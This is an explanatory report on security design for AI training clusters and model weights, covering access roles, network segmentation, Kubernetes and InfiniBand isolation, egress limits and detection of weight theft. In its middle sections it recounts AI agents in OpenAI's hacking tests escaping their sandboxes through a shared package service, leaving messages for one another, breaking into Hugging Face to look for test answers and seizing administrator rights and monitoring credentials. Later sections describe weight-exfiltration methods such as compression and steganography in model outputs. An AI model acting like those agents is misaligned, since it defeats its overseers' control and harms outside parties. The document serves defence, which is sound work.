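A case at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, shows how much harm is still possible. In October 2024, posts spread on Chinese social media saying that an intern had wrecked training runs there. In the version Fortune (2024) reported, the intern injected code and altered parameters on a group of GPU machines, causing up to $10 million in damage, then sat in meetings about the problem "pretending to be clueless."

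ByteDance confirmed part of the story on 19 October (Lv, 2024, *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*). An intern on its commercial technology team had "maliciously interfered" with a research project's training jobs, according to the translation in Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*. ByteDance had dismissed the intern in August and informed his university. Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million* reports that the company said its official projects and business were unaffected and denied rumours of losses in the millions of dollars and thousands of GPUs.

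In November the company sued the former intern, Tian Keyu. Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* reported that the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing had accepted the suit. ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) noted that suing an intern for so much was unusual in China. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance alleged that Tian had tampered with the project's code in June and July because he was unhappy about how resources were allocated. These are one side's allegations, and the reports predate any judgment. In December, Yicai Global reported that a paper from ByteDance and Peking University, with Tian as first author, had won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

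If ByteDance's account is right, Tian attacked his own team's work, and a well-designed role for that team might have given him all the access he needed. Requiring a second person's approval could have stopped him. But his team's work was a research project, and the invented lab lets research code run unreviewed, so the lab would have been exposed to the same sabotage. It can reduce the risk with little effort by letting people change only their own experiments and recording who changed what. It accepts the remaining risk to chips and working hours so that research can move faster. That is reasonable for small experiments, but much less so for a run that occupies half the cluster for a month.

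### Nationality as an attribute

A lab chooses most of its attributes, but a government can impose one. NIST's guide lists nationality and US-person status among the attributes a system may hold about a user. The two differ because US export law generally treats lawful permanent residents as US persons, whatever their nationality. A "foreign person" is roughly anyone who is not a US person.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a licence to release two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person inside or outside the United States, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees. The government's letter did not detail the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials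 had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the weakness was too narrow to justify withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers that day. Its foreign-person employees also lost access. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation, and Anthropic began restoring access. The settlement covered only those two models, so any developer could receive a similar letter about its next model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need internal controls that check the nationality of people using AI.

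For employees, the technical part is fairly simple. With the mixed design, a lab adds one rule that removes execute permission on the named models from anyone recorded as a foreign person. If it used only roles, it would have to split each one by nationality, turning 20 roles into as many as 40. The rule must also apply to the compute jobs that employees submit. These run under service accounts, which have no nationality, so unless each job carries the status of the person who started it, a researcher barred from a model could still submit a job that loads it.

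Deciding what the rule should cover is harder. An article in Homeland Security News Wire argues that a model's output can be export-controlled in some cases. Someone testing whether an unreleased model can help with chemical weapons might then receive controlled information. If so, the lab would have to restrict some evaluation results as well as the model.

Nationality may also be the wrong test for access. The article cites reporting by The Information that administration officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models at US labs, and that industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive order. Such a rule would be easy to check, but the article proposes that the government instead publish a framework for vetting foreign staff by risk, so that they can keep contributing. A national security memorandum issued a week before the Anthropic letter had already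 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting personnel.

Vetting people by risk is a better basis for access than nationality, which is a poor predictor of what a particular person will do. ByteDance's alleged saboteur had a grievance about resources, which someone of any nationality might have. But vetting is slow, and companies can't see the intelligence that would make it reliable, so its success depends largely on whether the government's help arrives. Vetting also doesn't protect a company from another letter like the one in June, which made no exception for people a company trusted.

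The lab should record vetting results and legal status as separate attributes. Vetting results can help decide day-to-day access, but the access rules should use legal status only where the law requires it. The lab can also test a nationality rule without enforcing it, to see who would lose access. For example, if most of its 25 cluster administrators are foreign persons, it will need a plan to keep the machines running without them.

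## Dividing the cluster into segments

Roles protect a checkpoint only while the software that enforces them works as intended. An attacker who finds a flaw in that software, or takes over an administrator's account, can do things that no role permits. Segments limit how far such an attacker gets, as long as the barriers between them don't all depend on the same software and administrators.

Supercomputing centres have worked on this problem for decades, because they also let many people run their own code on shared machines. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory keeps the users of its high-performance computing (HPC) systems apart. Nearly all of them write code, but few are programmers by training, and their first versions have bugs and no security. Prout and colleagues see little hope of making all that code secure,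 since much of it comes from outside and universities get a new class of users every autumn. The laboratory instead tries to give each user what feels like a personal supercomputer.

NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues) sets out a coarser division, a reference architecture with four zones: access, management, computing and data storage (Guo, 2024). Users log in through the access zone. Administrators also log in there, then log in again to reach the management zone, according to HPCwire's (2023) coverage of the draft. In May 2026 NIST added *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), which adapts NIST's moderate baseline of security controls to these systems.

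Prout and colleagues object that zoning divides a system into a few large areas without controlling who can reach what inside each one. User separation provides that control, but it depends on every machine enforcing it correctly, and an intruder with full rights on a machine can switch much of it off. A training cluster therefore needs both a few segments for its most sensitive work and separation between users within each segment.

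### Accounts and directories

The strongest ordinary barrier in a cloud is a separate account, which Microsoft's Azure calls a subscription and Google calls a project. By default, nobody in one account can use private resources in another. If the invented lab keeps its frontier checkpoints in one account and its small experiments in another, a misconfigured experiment can't expose the checkpoints. The lab can also give only a handful of its 25 cluster administrators rights in the frontier account.

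Separate accounts often share one identity domain, meaning a single directory of users, groups and login rules. Whoever administers the directory can reset a password or add someone to a group, and so get into every account that relies on it. If the frontier account has its own directory, administrators of the shared one can't get into it in this way. However, researchers then need another login, and the lab has to remove people from a second directory when they leave.

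Any software with rights in both accounts reconnects them. The system that installs software updates is a common example, because it needs broad rights wherever it installs them.

### Inside a Kubernetes cluster

Kubernetes runs each job as one or more pods. A pod is a group of containers on one machine, and a container is a program bundled with the files it needs. Administrators can divide a cluster into namespaces, perhaps one for each team. A role binding gives a person or service account a role in one namespace, while a cluster role binding grants a role across the whole cluster.

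Every pod runs under a service account and has all of that account's permissions. By default, Kubernetes puts a token for the account inside the pod, where any code can use it, including a downloaded library or a command written by an AI agent. If the lab links the service account to a cloud role that can read the checkpoint store, the pod can read the store too.

Someone who can create pods in a namespace can normally run them under any service account there, so in practice they hold the permissions of all those accounts. Sixty people at the invented lab can reach the frontier checkpoint this way. The lab should give the frontier service account its own namespace, where only the system that launches approved jobs can create pods.

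Even careful role bindings don't isolate one team from another, because RBAC in Kubernetes only checks requests to the control plane, the software that starts pods and keeps the cluster's settings. Two pods on the same machine share an operating system kernel, the core program that manages memory, files and devices. Code that breaks out of one pod's container and takes over the machine can read the other pod's memory and token without sending a request to the control plane. Some supporting software, such as the drivers that attach storage, also runs on every machine under a service account with cluster-wide rights. Kubernetes also has a built-in group, system:masters, whose members bypass RBAC checks.

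Admission rules partly close this gap. They apply to requests that RBAC has already allowed, and can reject a pod that asks for full rights on its machine or access to the machine's own disk. They can't fix a kernel flaw, and a cluster administrator can remove them.

Namespaces don't separate network traffic either. Pods can usually contact any other pod in the cluster until an administrator adds network policies. With a default-deny policy, the network drops every connection except those that another policy allows, such as one from evaluation pods to the store of held-out tests. An intruder then can't search the cluster for badly protected services, but any allowed connection may lead to a service with much wider access than the pod has. A lab also has to check that its network software enforces these policies, because some products accept them without applying them.

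A separate Kubernetes cluster for the frontier segment, with its own control plane and machines, avoids most of these weaknesses. It costs more to run and leaves fewer machines for everyone else to share.

### Partitions and whole machines

Many training clusters use Slurm, a job scheduler that originated in supercomputing. Slurm can group machines into partitions and restrict each partition to certain users, which keeps other people's jobs off those machines. It does not control access to the login machines, file systems and networks that the partitions may share.

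Schedulers normally place jobs from several users on one machine. Lincoln Laboratory now gives each machine to one user at a time, and only that user's other jobs can fill the remaining space. This prevents users from attacking each other's jobs on a shared machine, and a job that runs out of memory can crash only its owner's work. Users can log in only to machines where they have a job running, so someone with a stolen password can't move freely through the cluster.

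The laboratory also hides each user's running programs and queued jobs from other users, since a job's name, command or directory can reveal private information. At an AI developer, these details could reveal a secret project. The setting that hides programs was already protecting the laboratory against a flaw in Slurm when the flaw became public in 2020. Support staff still need to find out whose job is slowing a machine down, so those on an approved list can lift the restriction for a login session.

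Other centres have taken up some of this. A poster by Whitehurst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes job-by-job tests to catch leaks between categories of data. The tests cover Slurm's isolation and a firewall developed at Lincoln Laboratory.

### The fast network between accelerators

An ordinary firewall allows or blocks traffic by address and port number, which helps little when a researcher has just written the program and picked its port at random. Lincoln Laboratory's firewall instead checks which user is running the program at each end. It allows the connection if both programs belong to the same user, and members of a project group can choose to open their programs to one another.

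This firewall covers TCP and UDP, the protocols that carry most network traffic. Training jobs exchange much of their data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine's network adapter reads or writes another machine's memory without passing the data through either operating system. A firewall in the operating system therefore cannot inspect it. Sending the traffic through the operating system would add the delay that RDMA is meant to avoid, and delays of a few milliseconds can seriously slow a large job. The software that coordinates such jobs rarely protects the traffic either. Prout and colleagues note that frameworks for the widely used message passing interface (MPI) neither encrypt data nor check the other machines' identity.

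InfiniBand, a common network of this type, uses partition keys to separate segments. A central program called the subnet manager gives each adapter a table of keys, and the adapter discards packets whose key isn't in its table. In each 16-bit key, 15 bits identify the partition and one marks the adapter as a full or limited member. Full members can communicate with every member of the partition, but limited members only with full members.

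The lab could make all the machines in a frontier job full members of one partition and limited members of a second, in which only the storage servers are full members. The machines could then exchange slices of the weights and load data from storage, but they couldn't reach the machines of another job.

Partition keys apply to adapters, so they don't separate two users on the same machine. This is another reason to give each user whole machines. The keys don't encrypt anything, and whoever controls the subnet manager can change every partition. The storage servers also stay connected to every job, so they need particularly good protection.

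### File systems and object stores

A shared file system looks like an ordinary directory on every machine, so any program can open a checkpoint by its path. Linux normally lets a file's owner decide who else can access it (discretionary access control), but Lincoln Laboratory removes most of that choice. People can share files only through approved project groups, and a data steward for each group, usually the project leader, approves its members. The laboratory also modified the Linux kernel so that ordinary users can't make a file accessible to everyone, even if they change its permissions by hand. Support staff can relax this restriction for a session to publish a data set or an AI model for all users.

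These limits prevent careless sharing, but they offer less protection against someone who has taken over a machine. Many shared file systems rely on each machine to report which user is asking for a file, so an intruder with full rights on the machine can pose as any user. The lab should make the checkpoint directory available only on machines in the frontier segment.

Object stores, such as the storage buckets that cloud companies offer, require a credential with every request, so an intruder on a machine gets only what that machine's credentials allow. But a mistaken rule or an overly broad token, like the one behind Microsoft's 2023 leak, can open an entire bucket to the internet. The lab can add a second barrier by accepting requests for checkpoints only from the frontier segment's network. Object stores also tend to be slower, so training jobs copy data to local disks, which someone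 then has to clear.

### Containers and virtual machines

Containers are useful for packaging software, but they confine it weakly because they share a kernel, and one flaw in that kernel can let code escape from any of them. gVisor, a tool from Google, puts a layer between the container and the kernel that handles most of the program's requests itself. A virtual machine isolates the program more strongly by giving it its own kernel on simulated hardware. Micro virtual machines are stripped-down versions that start quickly enough to run one for each task.

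An intruder trying to escape a virtual machine has to break its kernel and then the software that simulates the hardware. Sandboxing doesn't help if the network lets the sandboxed program contact a vulnerable service elsewhere. Stronger isolation can also slow work down, and processor flaws can undermine it. Prout and colleagues cite performance losses of 15 to 40 percent from the fixes for two such flaws, Spectre and Meltdown. A sensible compromise is to use virtual machines for code nobody has reviewed, especially code from AI agents, and to run reviewed training code directly on machines that a single job occupies.

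### OpenAI's clusters in 2024

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a design that combined many of these layers. The company ran its research clusters on Azure and managed jobs with Kubernetes. It used Microsoft's Entra ID for identities and an internal service called AccessManager for access requests. RBAC limited what workloads could do, and admission rules limited containers' privileges and network access.

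OpenAI's network denied outbound traffic by default and allowed only an approved list of destinations. OpenAI kept this list short by using private links to cloud services where it could, and it also used private links to connect the storage for research weights. It used gVisor for "some higher-risk tasks", so other tasks presumably ran in ordinary containers. The design also allowed exceptions when research needed them, with other controls to compensate.

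This design was sound for its time and more detailed than what most developers have published. Two years later, OpenAI's own models bypassed it through a service they had permission to use.

### The package service

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. In the test, ExploitGym, a model tries to break into pieces of software. Each model worked as an agent in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents still needed to install software, so the sandboxes could contact Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI hosted internally. Artifactory could contact the internet to fetch packages, and many sandboxes logged in to it with the same credential.

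The sandboxes had no direct connection to one another or to the internet, but all could reach both indirectly through Artifactory. The agents had already discovered this during training runs in May, when they left files in Artifactory asking other agents for help. The files came to serve as a message board. They needed no security flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given them a credential that could write to Artifactory. Later that month they exploited a flaw to make Artifactory contact the internet for them, and in late June they gained administrator rights over it.

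Artifactory failed under the load on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it without the shared credential, blocked the flaw it knew about and restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again by another route and started a new message board, this time writing messages as directory names. The repair had left Artifactory connected to both the sandboxes and the internet, so the agents needed only one more weakness to get out again.

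OpenAI's outbound controls worked better against direct access to the internet. On 9 July an agent took over the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there, but the controls blocked it. The agent then went through Artifactory. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) concludes that a workload that takes over any approved destination can reach whatever that destination can reach. GitLab sells security products, but the incident supports this conclusion well.

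Over the following days the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets, to look for answers to the test. Redwood Research, which investigated without payment from OpenAI, found that about 1,200 agents were not isolated as they should have been.

On 19 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own systems. They took over the machine that ran Artifactory and read 956 secrets from the company's cloud, including credentials for its security monitoring. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they also gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported the company's virtual machines. OpenAI says the events affected no customer data.

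An alert had gone off at 12:03 UTC that day, the agents took over the machine at 15:59, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. Segments give staff time to respond, but here the agents used most of that time. Redwood Research did not examine this part of the incident, so the public account comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate its own failure, but it could have left things out.

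The invented lab probably has a dozen shared services like Artifactory, for packages, container images, logs, monitoring and backups. It should add each one to its graph of effective access, with arrows from every segment that can contact the service and to everything the service can reach. If four segments use one package service that stores files, each has a possible path to the other three. The lab can instead run a separate copy of the package service in each segment, make it read-only for jobs, and have another system bring in approved packages from outside. The copies then need no internet connection.

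### One credential for several clusters

Hugging Face had divided its infrastructure into several Kubernetes clusters, which should have contained the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported only that the attacker had collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

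trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, an analysis of the fuller account, reports that an internal connector used one credential across clusters and that the credential belonged to system:masters, the group that skips RBAC checks. With it, the agent became administrator of two clusters within one second. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* attributes the group membership to a provisioning error.

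OpenAI's report describes the connector's credential as weaker. In its version, the agent used it to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations and gained "administrator-equivalent, read-only" access to a cluster. Hugging Face is better placed to know what its own credential allowed. In both versions, though, a credential from one cluster gave the agent broad access to another, so the boundary between them offered little protection.

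The storage driver's service account was also a weak point. According to trackr.live, it could create pods throughout the cluster, and the agent used this permission to take over machines. Hugging Face had granted the permission through RBAC, so no access check failed. A lab can avoid both problems by issuing a separate credential for each cluster and by listing the service accounts that can create pods outside their own namespace. Hugging Face said it had replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and tightened its admission controls.

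### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first blocked the sandboxes' access to Artifactory on 20 July, and it later removed the service from that environment entirely. It required every workload there to run in a micro virtual machine and at first denied all outbound traffic. It also started rebuilding the compromised cluster from scratch.

The longer-term design has two independent layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network boundaries. The remaining shared services must not offer a less protected way around the barriers.

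OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says that the company had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, the access that people and software hold all the time. It gives no figures for either change.

OpenAI also had to secure the research model itself. It locked down the weights by 23 July, but even with many people searching during the emergency, it took six more days to find and shut down a little-used checkpoint from the same family. OpenAI then moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage and deleted the available copies from their original locations.

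These changes slowed research. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, because of the incident and early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical level of hacking ability. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stopped for longer and restarted only on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, and in mid-August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move. The expanded monitoring that accompanied the new barriers uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model use it monitors.

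Much of this delay came from adding barriers to a system already in heavy use. A developer that separates its riskiest workloads from the start still pays for engineers and machines, but it has less reason to stop training.

### The cost in spare machines

Segments with their own machines also need more machines in total. Teams' demand for computing varies, and a busy team can't use machines that sit idle in another team's segment.

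The square-root staffing rule, from the mathematics of queues, gives a rough estimate. If jobs keep *R* machines (or nodes) busy on average, the pool needs about

*N* = *R* + *β*√*R*

nodes, where *β* is a factor that rises with the service the lab wants to offer. With *β* = 1.5, about one job in twelve has to wait in the standard model, which assumes that jobs arrive at random and use one node each. The square root appears because random demand with an average of *R* typically varies by about √*R*.

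Suppose the invented lab's jobs use 100 nodes on average. One shared pool needs 100 + 1.5 × 10 = 115 nodes. If the lab splits the work equally among four pools, each pool needs 25 + 1.5 × 5 = 32.5 nodes, for a total of 130. The spare capacity doubles from 15 nodes to 30, and average use falls from 87 percent to 77 percent. In general, splitting a pool into *k* equal parts multiplies the spare capacity by √*k*.

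Larger jobs make this worse, because demand then rises and falls in bigger steps. If every job needs *m* nodes at once, the spare capacity becomes *β*√(*mR*). The totals for the lab, rounded to whole nodes, are:

| Size of each job | One pool | Two equal pools | Four equal pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 node | 115 | 121 | 130 |
| 4 nodes | 130 | 142 | 160 |

The formula stops being useful for very large jobs. A 50-node training run can start in the shared pool of 115 once enough nodes are free, but it can never start in a pool of 32 or 33, even though the lab owns 130 nodes. A 30-node run would fit in one of the smaller pools, but it would have to wait until nearly all the nodes there were free, and the scheduler would have to hold nodes idle while it waited.

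The lab can reduce the number of extra nodes it needs by using only two pools of machines, one for frontier work and one for everything else, and separating teams within each pool through namespaces, file permissions and whole-machine scheduling. For small jobs, two pools need six more nodes than a single pool. Unreviewed code can run in virtual machines in the second pool.

It can also move nodes between the pools when a large run begins or ends. Each move takes the node out of use while staff or software clear its disks and memory, reinstall its operating system and change its partition keys. If the disks and memory aren't cleared, part of the frontier weights could remain on a machine that any researcher can use.

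## Letting researchers use a model without copying its weights

Wiping machines between jobs achieves little if researchers keep checkpoints in their own directories. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, that AI developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but would probably confine them to data centres eventually.

Preventing researchers from copying a model's weights is practical only if they can do their work without a copy. Mediated access means using a model through an interface that never releases the weights. It lets the invented lab give four of its roles execute permission on frontier checkpoints without read permission. It also fits RAND's caps for SL3, which allow far more people to run code on the weights than to copy them.

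### What each kind of research needs

| What the researcher needs | Form of access | What can leak | Work it slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Inference interface | Behaviour, which someone can imitate | Very little |
| Log-probabilities | Inference interface with extra output | The final layer, if complete lists leave | Detailed comparisons of checkpoints |
| Activations | Activation interface, or code run beside the weights | Other layers, if enough data leaves | Exploratory interpretability |
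| Gradients | Code run beside the weights | As much data as the weights themselves | Work with unusual tools |
| A modified model | Managed fine-tuning job | Behaviour, and memorized training data | Research on new training methods |
| The raw file | Temporary approved access | Everything | Repairs and format changes |

An inference interface is enough for researchers who need only the model's answers. It accepts a prompt, runs the model on machines the researcher can't log in to, and returns text. A thief could train another model on those answers, but Brown, Rivera and colleagues note in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that such imitations typically perform much worse than the original.

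An interface that prevents people from copying a model's weights doesn't prevent unauthorized use of the model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned in April 2026 that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. Nobody took any weights, but the route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models.

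Some evaluations need log-probabilities, which show how much probability the model gave each possible next token (a word or part of a word). These reveal more than text does. Suppose the lab's model computes scores for 100,000 tokens from 16,384 internal numbers. Every list of scores is then a mixture of the same 16,384 patterns, and someone who collects enough complete lists can work out the layer that produces them. Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 attack that stole a model's exact final layer through an API. In the lab's model, that layer would be about 0.2 percent of a trillion weights, so the leak would be small. The lab can return only the top 20 scores for each token and compute anything that needs the full list on its own systems.

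### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers need activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text. They often want to change these numbers too, for example by blanking out one layer's output to see whether the model's answer changes.

The obvious design sends activations to the researcher's own machine, but the amount of data is very large. If the lab's model has 100 layers and each outputs 16,384 two-byte numbers per token, one token produces about 3.3 MB of activations. Twenty gigabytes would hold the activations for about 6,100 tokens, or roughly nine pages of text. Researchers who train a probe, a small program that learns to recognize a concept in the activations, may want one layer's activations for a billion tokens, which would take up 33 TB.

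Activations can also reveal weights. Much of a layer's computation is multiplying its input by a fixed table of weights. If each input is a list of 16,384 numbers, anyone with 16,384 sufficiently varied inputs and the matching outputs can solve for the table. This takes about twice as much data as the table itself contains, so it is an inefficient way to steal a model, but an activation interface with no limit on volume would allow it.

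Sending the code to the weights makes more sense than copying the weights. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Wallace and Bau, 2024) describes the best-known public example, a pair of tools built for academics who can't afford to host large models. A researcher writes an experiment in the style of PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library. NNsight records the steps as an "intervention graph" without running them immediately, then sends the graph to NDIF, a shared service that already has the model loaded. NDIF runs the steps and returns the results. According to NDIF, NNsight supports all fundamental PyTorch operations, gives access to activations, gradients and parameters, and lets users switch easily between local and remote execution.

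NDIF, a shared service for studying the internals of large models, is good evidence that remote interfaces can serve interpretability research. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed the literature and found a growing gap in the study of these internals, and a shared service gives more people access to such models. But NDIF serves open-weight models, which anyone can download, so it doesn't need to keep the weights secret. It gives users access to model "parameters", which are the weights themselves. A lab with private weights that copied the design would have to block requests for parameters and cap the size of every result.

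Those checks are easier on a graph than on an arbitrary program because the server can inspect each step before running it. A researcher could still disguise weights as ordinary results, so the cap on output matters more than inspection. Researchers who need a new kind of operation have to wait until someone adds it.

Gradients show how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. A full set has one number for each weight, so for the lab's checkpoint it could take up 2 TB. Researchers should therefore work with gradients on the system that stores the weights and export only summaries, such as which layers matter most for a task.

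### Fine-tuning and debugging

In a managed fine-tuning job, the researcher uploads examples and chooses settings, and the service trains the model and returns a name for the new version. The researcher can query that version but never receives its weights. This works well for standard methods, but someone inventing a new training method needs to change the training code. The lab then has to treat the job like any other code that runs on machines that hold the weights.

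Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common shortcut for fine-tuning, trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. For a table of 16,384 by 16,384 weights, an add-on of rank 16 has 1/512 as many numbers. The lab could let researchers keep the add-on files with much less worry because they don't work without the original model, though they may still contain traces of sensitive training data.

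Debugging a training system without copying the weights is harder. When a run crashes, an engineer may want to see what was in memory. On a machine with eight current GPUs, that can be more than a terabyte of data, including a slice of the weights. Crash reports and performance traces also tend to end up in shared directories and chat threads.

The lab can often reproduce a fault by using a model of the same shape filled with random numbers, which uses the same memory and network traffic. This will reproduce most crashes and slowdowns, but not faults that depend on the real weights, such as a run whose error suddenly jumps after three weeks. Engineers can investigate those in a remote session inside the frontier segment, where their tools can read memory but can't send files out. In a few cases, engineers will still need the raw file, which they can access under a temporary grant that a second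 person approves.

### Limits on what leaves

All these interfaces depend on an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a segment or the cluster. The default-deny network rules described earlier control only where that data can go.

A 2 TB checkpoint is 16 trillion bits, so it takes about 27 minutes to leave at 10 Gbit/s. If the lab lets only 20 GB a day out of the frontier segment, an average of less than 2 Mbit/s, the same theft takes 100 days. A thief can shorten that by compressing the weights:

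| Version of the checkpoint | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 20 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 100 days |
| Compressed to a quarter | 500 GB | 7 minutes | 25 days |
| Compressed 16 times | 125 GB | 100 seconds | 6 days |
| Compressed 100 times | 20 GB | 16 seconds | 1 day |

Compression to a quarter of the original size is routine, so the lab should plan for 25 days at most. The lower rows come from Brown and colleagues, who pointed out that a thief, unlike a company serving customers, can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with more training. They compressed a model of 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, retrained it on a billion tokens, and lost only 1.6 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. A model of 7 billion weights, compressed to about 1.5 bits per weight and retrained on far less text, fell from 70.5 to 48.5. They based their case for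 100-fold compression on how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals, and did not fully test how well that model then performed. Six days is therefore a sensible pessimistic estimate for a frontier model, and one day is speculative.

The arithmetic also assumes that the limit covers the whole segment. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an attacker who takes over 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If the lab allowed each server 20 GB a day, the attacker would have the full checkpoint in under 15 minutes. The limit must also cover backups, software updates and shared services like Artifactory, and it doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk.

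A limit on outgoing data works only if someone notices the theft before it is complete. Google took nineteen months to find Ding's oldest uploads, and at that pace a limit that made copying the weights take 100 days would not have protected them. A limit also doesn't protect small secrets, such as training methods and passwords.

A further cap on each person makes insider theft much slower. If the lab divides its 20 GB equally among 100 people, each can take out 200 MB a day. One person would then need 10,000 days to remove the full checkpoint, or 625 days for a copy compressed 16 times. Most researchers would rarely reach the cap, because 200 MB is a lot of text. Interpretability researchers would reach it right away, which is another reason to let them store activations inside the segment.

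Even with restrictions on copying weights, the lab has to send a finished model to the servers that handle customer requests, keep a backup in another building, and perhaps spread a training run over two sites. It can extend the protected boundary to include the second site, or let approved systems send encrypted checkpoints over a separate route. That route needs especially close control because it can carry the entire model in minutes.

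In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls as part of its ASL-3 standard, which it designed to stop sophisticated attackers without state backing. The standard included more than 100 security controls, among them two-party authorization for access to weights. Anthropic's systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company hoped eventually to set rates so low that a thief would struggle to finish before being detected, even after compromising much of its system. It didn't give a rate, so outsiders can't do the arithmetic above for Anthropic. Anthropic said that setting limits had the side benefit of forcing it to learn how data was leaving its internal systems.

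Isolating the network completely would be stricter still. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* recorded doubts in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October the company had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments soon.

### Hiding weights in the model's answers

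An inference server has to send out answers, so an attacker who controls it can hide pieces of the weights in those answers by choosing between equally plausible words, a form of steganography. An intruder or a dishonest administrator could do this, but an ordinary researcher using the interface can't.

Brown and colleagues estimate the time in days as

*T* = *Mc* / (*ENs*)

where *M* is the size of the model in bits, *c* is the fraction left after compression, *E* is the number of bits each user receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and *s* is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. They assume a 3.6 TB model, 200,000 accounts, ten pages of text per account per day and *s* = 0.1. The theft would take 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If each account also receives one image a day, the compressed theft takes less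 than four days. A lab can reduce this risk by generating images and audio on separate servers that never hold the main model's weights.

Rinberg and colleagues proposed having a trusted server check the model's answers. A language model chooses each token partly with random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. If the developer fixes the seed in advance, the trusted server can repeat the calculation and check whether the inference server returned the right token. They estimated that this would slow theft at least 200-fold, so with 1,000 GB of traffic a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

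The check is difficult in practice because honest servers also produce mismatches. Tiny rounding differences can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one mismatch in 41 to 87 percent of honest responses, depending on the model. They turned the 2025 method by Rinberg and colleagues into an alarm that goes off at the first token it classes as dangerous. In tests with an attacker who didn't know the seed, the alarm missed every attack and went off on every honest stream. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine the evidence from many tokens, so this result counts against only one simple use of their method.

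Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead add up evidence over many responses and give more weight to mismatches that rounding can't easily explain. Their detector caught every attack by someone without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses, and raised no false alarms in the tests. An attacker who knew the seed could hide much better. On one model, the detector caught no such attacks within 250 responses, even at 0.03 bits per token.

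At that rate, leaking the lab's 2 TB checkpoint would take more than 500 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400, or about 30 responses of the length used in the tests. The lab should keep keys off its inference servers and treat the seed as a credential. Anthropic has built a prototype of this kind of verification that runs on its production traffic. By October 2026, the signing system Anthropic introduced while building it had caught one rare, harmless fault.

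Compressing the answers allows a tighter limit. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a language model adapted to each topic to compress chatbot text losslessly to about a tenth of its size. If the lab's 20 GB a day were all text, the lab could cut the limit to about 2 GB, and stealing an uncompressed checkpoint would take 1,000 days. However, both ends must run the compression model identically, because the same rounding differences can make decoding fail.

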